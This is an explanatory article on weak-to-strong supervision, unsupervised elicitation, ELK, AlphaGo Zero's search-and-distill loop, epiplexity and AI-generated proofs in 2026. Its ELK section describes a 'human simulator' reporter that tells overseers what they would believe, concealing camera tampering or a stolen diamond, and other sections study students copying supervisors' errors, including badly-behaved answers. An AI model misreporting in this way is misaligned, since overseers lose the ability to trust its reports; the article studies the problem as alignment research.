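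Trusted labels beat true ones at chess mainly because of the puzzles the filter picked. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. Some of the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves were also better than the official ones, according to Stockfish. The method did less well with another family of models, OLMo 2, where a 13-billion-parameter student scored 41.5% when trained on trusted labels and 54.5% when trained on true ones.

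Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. With the filter, a chain of Qwen3 students ended at 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for a single step from the smallest model. Without it, the figures were 39.1% and 38.1%. The extra information came from the true labels the filter relied on. For general knowledge, these labels came from a different benchmark, but for chess they came from the same collection of puzzles. Where such labels exist, a natural alternative is to train the student on them directly.

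### Training without a supervisor

Since an untrained student can already account for most of a high PGR, one may ask whether it needs a supervisor at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor and had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization or ICM, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

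score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions).

The model computes the probability of each label from all the other labelled examples, so the first term is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. The second term enforces simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. Without the second term, the model sometimes gives every item the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

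The search typically starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps a change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues. The model then trains on the finished labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models and compared the results with those from training on other labels.

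| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

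Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so their supervision would have limited the model's performance.

The model already had all the knowledge in these labels. People supplied the question and the logical rule, and the search brought out the answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the same point theoretically, with the pretrained model as the prior. The pipeline as a whole is therefore semi-supervised, even though the search uses no labels.

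Some of the gain may not need the search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, reran the comparison on the same datasets with simpler methods. Putting examples with random labels into the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about the answers, but they can show the model the form of the task, which a base model may not pick up from the question alone.

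Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task on which their method, ICM, had to fail. The task was to pick the better of two poems, and they arbitrarily defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, as the information limit requires, because nothing in the model's pretraining or in the question pointed to that preference. Even poor labels from someone who knew the rule would have done better than ICM.

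Human labels also did better on a more practical test. Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons, using either ICM's labels or high-quality human ones. The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average, and it was right 66% of the time on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were close to chance. The human labels had therefore supplied information that ICM's search could not get from the model. However, the assistants they then trained with these reward models scored about the same on average. The assistant based on ICM's labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

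These methods may also look better on benchmarks than they are, because truth is the most obvious pattern in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used datasets where it was not. They tested prompting methods, including one related to ICM that needs less compute, and linear classifiers on a model's internal activity, including contrast-consistent search. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training itself.

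When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. In a real application without true labels, nobody would see these failures in the test scores.

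A small number of true labels on an easy task sometimes helped. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods ranked harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. No method trained on data that was at least 99% harmless ranked a random pair correctly more than 75% of the time. A linear classifier trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger was correct 87% of the time using the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, and 67% of the time using those of an 8-billion-parameter model.

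## When a student copies its supervisor, and whether this can be detected

A student that fits weak labels as closely as possible copies its supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain training on unlimited weak labels should produce a perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

The supervisor that always misreads double negatives shows why the number of labels matters. The correct rule disagrees with 30% of its labels, and a rule that copies the misreading disagrees with 10%. The average surprise per label is therefore H(0.3), or 0.88 bits, under the correct rule and H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, under the copying rule, so each label shifts the evidence towards copying by about 0.41 bits on average. If the student's prior knowledge favours the correct rule by a million to one, or about 20 bits, about 50 labels are enough to cancel that advantage. If it favours the correct rule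 by a billion to one, only about 25 more are needed.

This argument applies only to errors that the student can represent. If it can't represent them, some misfit remains however many labels it receives, but even unlimited labels don't guarantee that it improves on the supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses linear regression on data that include a minority group. If the group makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data and of the items the supervisor labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels. In the linear models of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the number of weak labels determines whether the student keeps more of the supervisor's useful signal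 or more of its noise.

### Signs of copying in language models

Burns and colleagues looked for copying by tracking their students' accuracy on true labels during training. On the reward modelling task, students only slightly larger than their supervisors usually improved throughout. When the difference in size was greater, accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the student had seen every example once. These students were learning the general pattern of their supervisors' errors, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises particular examples over repeated passes.

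To estimate the damage, the experimenters used true labels to choose when to stop training. This raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, though picking the best of many noisy measurements slightly exaggerates the gain. Choosing by agreement with weak labels instead achieved only about a third of the gain on the language tasks.

Another sign is how often the student and supervisor agree. Suppose the supervisor is right on a share *w* of yes-or-no items, and the student repeats a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Then

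agreement = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*,

student's accuracy = *wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*).

With *w* = 70%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 60%, the two models agree on 81% of items and the student is right on 75%. A student that was always right would agree with this supervisor on 70% of items, so any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must come from shared errors. Burns and colleagues found that plain training often pushed agreement noticeably above that level on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer errors. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. The student's accuracy minus agreement is (1 − *w*)(1 − 2*b*), so on yes-or-no items this happens only when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

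Anyone can measure how often a student agrees with its supervisor without true labels, but interpreting the result requires knowing the supervisor's accuracy, *w*. Agreement of 81% shows copying if the supervisor is right 70% of the time, but a perfect student would also agree 81% of the time with a supervisor that is right 81% of the time.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy and the experimenters did not stop their training early. This goes against the limit argument. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when data are limited. The finding is also consistent with the calculation for double negatives, in which a student with a stronger initial preference for the correct rule needs more labels before it switches to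 another rule. It therefore doesn't show what larger students would do with many more labels.

### Errors that are easy to copy

How much a student copies also depends on the kind of error in its labels. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used some of the features, and the student used those plus others, so it could reproduce any answer the supervisor gave. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also tried adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate. The student then recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it removed the random errors and kept the others.

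They saw a similar contrast when fine-tuning whole language models on sets of labels with equal error rates. Students learned the errors quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but their accuracy often improved throughout training when the wrong labels were random.

In the most extreme test, each prompt ended with a remark that the answer was correct or incorrect, according to the weak label, and a question about what the student thought. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The student had the same pretrained knowledge as before, but copying the supervisor was now the easier way to fit the labels.

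This matters because people's opinions may be easy for future models to predict. A model trained on large amounts of human writing learns a lot about what people think and say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically teach it to imitate small language models. Burns and colleagues call this difference "imitation saliency" and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. They also tried stronger penalties on the weights, restricted updates to the network and extra random noise in the labels, but none of these improved the results. They note that such penalties might matter more for a student that fits its supervisor's labels well.

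### Reporting what a person would believe

Copying can also be undetectable in the training data, even when every label is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, in which an AI model operates a building's machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera would show under each possible plan, and people judge the predicted video.

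Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering. The problem is to extract that information from the predictor.

An obvious approach is to add a component, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts the results of the predictor's calculations into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

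| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond visibly safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by undetectable tampering | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds of case, both reporters fit it perfectly, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Which one training produces then depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Adding cases of the third kind makes things worse, because only the human simulator matches the person's mistaken labels.

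ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor knows, so one idea for penalising it is to reward answers that are harder to predict or that respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. Suppose a person watching the video would think the diamond 90% likely to be safe. A reporter could use irrelevant details of the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "yes" 90% of the time. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state but would still reveal nothing about the diamond.

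These counterexamples show that a training method can fail, but they don't show how often it will. Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a method as a game in which one side proposes a strategy and the other looks for any plausible case that defeats it. Their test case assumes a predictor that uses a Bayesian network. They accept that this is unrealistic, but argue that a method that works for real models should also work in this case.

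There is some evidence that correct labels on easy cases are not enough, even without a human simulator. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about the same as without the training, or slightly worse.

### Limiting the total weight of weak labels

If a student copies its supervisor because weak labels eventually outweigh its prior knowledge, one response is to limit the labels' combined influence, as *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* proposes. This LessWrong post from November 2025, which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and most typos make a sentence ungrammatical, so the reader learns much as they would from a corrected copy.

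A reply in the post's comments gives a version closer to AI training. Suppose 90% of a supervisor's answers are well-behaved and 10% are not. A student that can represent "always behave well" and "always behave badly", but not a 90–10 mixture, will choose the first because it fits the supervisor's answers better. A more capable student might also be able to represent the mixture, and would then copy it.

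For this reason, according to the LessWrong post, mimicry should return as the gap between student and supervisor grows, at least with enough data. The gap may have to be very large, because a student may need far more capacity than its supervisor to reproduce the supervisor's quirks, just as software that faithfully imitates an old games console needs a much more powerful computer than the console. This would be consistent with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors. Mimicry could return at a smaller gap if the student's pretraining data included a lot of text written by the supervisor.

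The post proposes using "virtual evidence", which shifts the odds of a claim without treating it as certain. For example, doubling the odds from 2:1 to 4:1 raises the probability from 67% to 80%. If every weak label shifted the odds equally, the student would still end up copying its supervisor, only more slowly. The post therefore suggests giving later labels less and less weight, so that the total never exceeds a fixed limit.

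It doesn't define "weight", which could be measured as the number of ordinary labels that would have the same effect. The table applies this measure to the misread double negatives, using average evidence. The student starts with odds of a million to one against the copying rule and even odds that the labels are pure guesses.

| Total weight | Correct rule against copying rule | Correct rule against guessing |
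|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 57,000 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 40 | 11 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 to 2,600,000 | 3,700 to 1 |

With a limit of 10, the student learns very little, and with a limit of 100, it learns the misreading. A limit of 40 works here, but choosing it requires knowing how strong the student's prior knowledge is and how systematic the supervisor's errors are. The post acknowledges that its formal details are rushed and that bounded updating gives no extra reason to expect superhuman performance or success in unfamiliar situations. It argues that weak-to-strong training mostly brings out behaviour resembling the pretraining data, so the student would perform at most about as well as the best humans in that data, unless the network's architecture happens to generalise further.

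### The same labels under two possible truths

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much weight to give its labels. Suppose a linear student can represent the truth. If its supervisor has a squared error of 1, all of which the student can represent, the student ends with an error of 1. If its supervisor has a squared error of 4, none of which the student can represent, the student ends with no error, even though this supervisor is less accurate.

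Li and Cai extend this to truths that the student cannot fully represent. Call the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent "inherited" and the rest "filtered". Call the squared error that the student would have even with unlimited true labels "missed". For a linear student that finds the best fit to its labels,

supervisor's error = inherited + filtered,

student's error = inherited + missed,

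gain = filtered − missed.

The student therefore improves on its supervisor only if the error it filters out is larger than the part of the truth it misses. The weak labels don't show whether this is the case. In Li and Cai's example of two possible truths, each item has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The numbers below are each function's weights on the features.

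| Function | *u* | *z* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Student trained on its labels | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth in world 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Truth in world 2 | −½ | 0 | −1 |

The average squared error of one function against another is the sum of the squared differences between their weights.

| World | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | −1 |
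| 2 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 | +3 |

In world 1, *v* is the only feature that the supervisor weighs correctly, and the student discards it. In world 2, the supervisor weighs *v* in the wrong direction, so discarding it helps. The items, the weak labels, the student and its misfit of 1 are the same in both worlds, so any method that doesn't use true labels will get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of them.

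This supervisor is very poor, since a model that always answered zero would have an error of only 1.25 in either world. But Li and Cai prove that the same problem can arise with well-trained supervisors. In another example, each of two supervisors learns the best possible rule from the one feature it can use, and both have an error of 5. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the error by 1/6 in one world and raises it by 2.5 in the other. Knowing the supervisors' accuracy in advance doesn't help, because it is the same in both worlds.

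Combining supervisors can reduce the risk. In the first example, Li and Cai include a second supervisor with weights of −2, 1 and −1, whose gains are the reverse of the first's. A student trained on one supervisor alone has an error of 4.25 in one world and 8.25 in the other, and switching supervisors swaps the two errors. A student trained on the average of their labels has an error of 2.25 in both worlds, because the large opposite weights on *u* cancel. The best mixture in each world would give an error of 2, but choosing it requires knowing which world is the actual one.

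### What a few true labels can settle

A small number of true labels can remove this uncertainty, because most of the gain is already measurable. If *f* is the truth, *g* the supervisor's answer and *s* the student's, then

gain = average of *g*² − average of *s*² − 2 × average of *f*(*g* − *s*).

Only the last term depends on the truth. In the example with two worlds, the first two averages are 6 and 5, and *g* − *s* is *v*, so the experimenter needs the average of *v* times the true answer. On any item, this product is 0.5 or 1.5 in world 1 and −0.5 or −1.5 in world 2, so one accurate label is enough to tell the worlds apart.

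If the true labels are noisy, Li and Cai show that the number needed to find the sign of the gain grows in proportion to

(noise variance / gain²) × log(1/δ),

where δ is the acceptable chance of getting it wrong. A gain half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. Checking many supervisors at once need not cost more if the same unknown quantity settles all of them. In simulations with between 2 and 256 such checks, about 100 labels were enough to get every sign right 90% of the time. When the unknown quantities were independent, the requirement rose from 175 labels to 749.

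Choosing the best mixture of *m* supervisors requires estimating at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers. If the true labels are +1 or −1, the expected excess error is at most (*m* − 1)/*n* with *n* labels. Five supervisors and 400 labels give a bound of 0.01. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce the requirement further.

For a simple linear model with normally distributed data, Li and Cai also estimate when training on the true labels alone becomes better. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the task has about 1,000 effective dimensions, and the best mixture of five supervisors leaves an avoidable error of 0.5. The weak supervisors then help until there are roughly 2,000 true labels (1,000/0.5). These results assume squared error and a linear student with fixed training settings, and all the experiments use simulated data. They therefore do not give label counts for fine-tuning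 a language model.

The true labels also have to cover the items the supervisor gets wrong. If those make up one item in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A larger sample would not help with the SmartVault, because people would mislabel undetectable tampering every time it appeared.

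## What search adds when the rules are known

A program that plays Go needs no weak supervisor, because the rules determine who has won. It can play out moves and train on the results. If it becomes stronger than any human player, the improvement must come from the rules, the program's design and the computation it uses.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and predicts the result with a value *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search looks ahead from the position, using the network as a guide. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with random network weights and repeated three steps.

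1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move and converts the counts into search probabilities, π, which it uses to choose its move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 or −1.
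3. The network trains on the recorded positions to predict both π and *z*. The updated network then guides the search in later games.

The search is the amplifying step and the training is the distilling step. The training loss is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c* × (sum of squared weights),

where *p* is the network's probability for a move and the sum runs over all moves. The loss is high if the network misjudges the winner or disagrees with the search. The last term is the same penalty on large weights that ridge regression uses.

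The search can overrule the network because it gives more simulations to moves that turn out well. At each point in a simulation, it picks the move with the highest

*Q* + *k* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to, *N* is the number of simulations from this point so far, *n* is the number that tried this move, and *k* is a constant. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but the positions after A average −0.2 and those after B average 0.5. With *k* = 1, after 100 simulations the search has tried A about 10 times and B about 90 times. The network then trains on probabilities of 10% and 90% instead of 80% and 20%.

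After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The researchers also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

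| Player, with five seconds a move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the trained network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search. Adding search raised the network's rating by more than 2,100 Elo points, so distillation had captured only part of what search could find.

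Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. This imitation network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, the computer scientist Satinder Singh argues that a program trained to imitate people can at best imitate them. Zhang and colleagues' chess models are a partial exception, since they outplayed the players they imitated by removing random mistakes. Search can go further by finding good moves that none of those players would have made.

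AlphaGo Zero had some prior knowledge besides the rules. Its network had a grid structure that matched the board, and its designers used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the best play. They also tuned the search settings in an earlier run. This knowledge helps the network apply what it learns in one position to others, though none of it is advice about strategy. Applying lessons across positions matters because each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10^172 arrangements, and the search evaluated fewer than six trillion positions in the three-day run.

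### A game small enough to solve by hand

In a simpler game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose a program knows only these rules. It can mark an empty pile as a loss for the player who faces it, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. It marks every other pile "unknown".

In each round, the program searches one move ahead from every pile, using the verdicts stored in the previous round. A pile is a win if some move leaves the opponent with a losing pile, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent with a winning one.

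| After round | 1–3 counters | 4 counters | 5–7 counters | 8 counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Win | Loss | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3 | Win | Loss | Win | Unknown |
| 4 | Win | Loss | Win | Loss |

A player with one to three counters can take them all. Four counters are a loss because every move leaves the opponent one to three. With five to seven, the player can leave the opponent with four, and so on. The program finds that multiples of four lose, although nobody supplied this fact and it never searched more than one move ahead.

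Storing the verdicts saves a lot of work. A game with 100 counters can go about 10^26 ways, but the program needs only 50 rounds of at most 300 lookups each to reach the verdict for 100 counters, which is at most 15,000 lookups.

The rules fix the verdict for an empty pile, so the program would succeed even if it started with random verdicts for all the other piles, as AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. The verdict for one counter would be correct after the first round, the verdict for two counters after the second, and every verdict up to 100 after 100 rounds. Without the fixed verdict, the loop would only rework its initial guesses.

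A stored table covers only the piles the program has examined. A learner that looks for short formulas might find the pattern and correctly evaluate a pile of 4,000 counters. In Go, nobody knows a comparably short and fast rule for good play, so a program that plays well without a long search has to store much more.

### Charging for time

The rules of the counters game determine every verdict before the program starts. So given the rules, the verdicts have zero Shannon entropy, and by the data processing inequality the loop cannot gain any information. The verdicts also have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can apply the rules and print every verdict.

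The same is true of chess and Go, although the short program would take impossibly long to run because it would have to examine every possible continuation. Because this program exists, AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing by these measures, even though its trained network takes up megabytes.

Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by limiting the observer's time. They consider only programs that can, within *T* steps, compute the probability of any possible data and generate samples. Each program P gives a two-part code for the data X. The sender transmits the program, followed by whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the data with its help. The average total length is

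|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible data. If P* is the program that makes this total smallest, then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|,

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can put into a program, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed a million times. A program that treats the coin as fair needs another million bits to specify the results. Including the bias might lengthen the program by 100 bits, but would reduce those million bits to about 469,000. So the data contain a lot of randomness and very little structure.

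For chess, the result depends on *T*. If *T* is large enough for an exhaustive search, the best program is short and the epiplexity is low. With less time, the observer can't run that program, and the best alternative may be a network with millions of parameters. The network's size then reflects structure that the observer doesn't have time to recompute from the rules. Xu and colleagues' measure also limits prediction time, but Finzi and colleagues include the time it takes to find the model.

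### What a pseudorandom generator proves

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines it. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, but one with limited time can do little better than treat each bit as a coin toss.

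For a generator with *n* bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that

H_T > *n* − 2 − *n*ε and S_T ≤ *c* + *n*ε,

where ε is the largest advantage an efficient test can have and *c* is a constant. If we ignore the small terms, a deterministic program has raised the time-bounded entropy from 256 bits to a million. The epiplexity has barely changed, because the output looks like noise and has no structure that the observer can learn.

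These theorems assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying large primes appears to be. A proof that they exist would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers have long regarded as an easier first step. P ≠ NP remains open, and even a proof of it would not show that one-way functions exist, because they must be hard to reverse on typical inputs and not just on the worst ones.

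The generator also leaves much of the puzzle about AlphaZero unsolved. It shows that computation can create apparent randomness, but AlphaZero's network contains useful structure. The theorem is much weaker on structure. It establishes that for some data, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Finzi and colleagues call this amount "very modest", and the proof doesn't identify which data have it.

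### Looking for structure in the output of simple programs

The evidence that computation can create structure is therefore mainly experimental. Finzi and colleagues tested language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly change according to a fixed rule. Each row had 64 cells, which started as random 0s and 1s. At each step, a cell's new value depended on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The models were given the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset for each rule had 100 million tokens.

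One way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how much the model improves on every token in the training run. If a token takes 5 bits to encode when it first appears in training but would take 3 bits after training, the 2-bit difference counts as structure the model has learned.

| Rule | New value of each cell | Apparent randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
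| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the 48 steps only shift the pattern 48 places, and the models learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, where recognisable patterns travel along the row and collide, they kept improving as they used more computation. All three programs are about equally short and ran for the same number of steps. So the amount of computation used to generate a dataset doesn't determine how much a student can learn from it.

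One weakness of the measure is that it can fall as computation increases. In another test with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this model had learned the simple rule. A low value can therefore mean either that a student has learned little or that it has found a short explanation.

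The estimates are also imprecise. Finzi and colleagues describe their method based on training improvements as heuristic. It typically gives values several times larger than their more rigorous method does, although the two usually rank datasets similarly. Both methods cover only neural networks, so they could miss a much shorter program of another kind.

Finzi and colleagues trained one set of models on chess games with the moves before the final board, and another on games with the board first. The board-first data had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were later more accurate at evaluating positions but no better at solving chess puzzles. Epiplexity can help explain how AlphaZero learned so much from short rules, but the evidence that it plays well still comes from its games.

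### Proofs by AI in 2026

Mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules, and they determine which arguments are valid. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6% of those the model tried. The manuscripts solve special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 problems, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

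The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well efficient programs can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, the following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

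A proof adds no Shannon information to the axioms, because the theorem already follows from them. But nobody had been able to derive these theorems, so the proofs make them available to people with limited time. The outputs therefore contain more usable information than anything the model's supervisors could have supplied.

How much a reader gains from a proof depends on the reader. A computer can check the Unique Games proof, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

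The contribution of search is harder to isolate here than in AlphaGo Zero, which started without any human games, because OpenAI's model had learned from human mathematics before it saw the problems. That training could greatly reduce how much search is needed. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 choices, each with ten options, only one of them right. A blind search would have to find one sequence among 10^1,000, which takes about 3,322 bits of guidance. A model that picks the right option 99% of the time would produce a complete proof about once in 23,000 attempts, so search and a proof checker would have to supply only about 14.5 of those bits. At 99.9% accuracy, more than a third of attempts would succeed.

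Real proofs can take many routes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the actual searches were small enough to suggest a similar division. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. The proof about the zeta function was an exception and probably took much more. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total token cost of finding the solutions for ten earlier results at roughly $2,000. Searches this small can succeed only if the model already tends to propose good steps. Some of that ability may come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is itself a form of search followed by distillation.

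The proofs combine known methods with new ones. The manuscript on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, and its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof cites much earlier work but also introduces "a completely new bizarre code". The model's results can also build on one another. Its proof about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Like the stored verdicts in the counters game, these theorems let a later search start from an earlier result. Outsiders cannot tell how much trial and error most of the proofs required, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten.

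The theorems in the model's pretraining data also follow from the axioms, so in Shannon's sense they added no information either. They stored the results of human searches. The pretraining data also recorded which definitions people find useful and which questions they consider important, and the axioms do not contain that information. OpenAI's choice of 4,000 problems depended on such judgments.

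### Facts that the rules do not imply

Suppose the players of the counters game decide that whoever takes the last counter loses. The same program will now find that the losing piles are one, five, nine and so on. It can solve either version but can't determine which one the players want, so they have to supply that one bit of information.

Computer-checked proofs have a similar limit. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant by the original conjecture, so somebody has to compare the statement with the conjecture. That is easy for the result on the zeta function, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's mathematical library.

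Facts can also be contingent, meaning the known rules allow them to be otherwise. If exactly one of 1,024 blood samples is infected and each is equally likely, no calculation can identify it without a test. Computation can still reduce the number of tests. Testing the samples one at a time could take 1,023 tests, but a laboratory that can test mixtures needs only ten, because each test can halve the number of candidates. No method that uses yes-or-no tests can average fewer than ten, because the answer has an entropy of ten bits and each test provides at most one.

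Which facts are contingent depends on what the program already knows. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, suggested that similar techniques could help with protein folding and the search for new materials. The laws of physics largely determine how a given protein folds, so better computation can replace some experiments. But those laws alone don't reveal which mutation a particular patient has, so a doctor must take a sample to find out.

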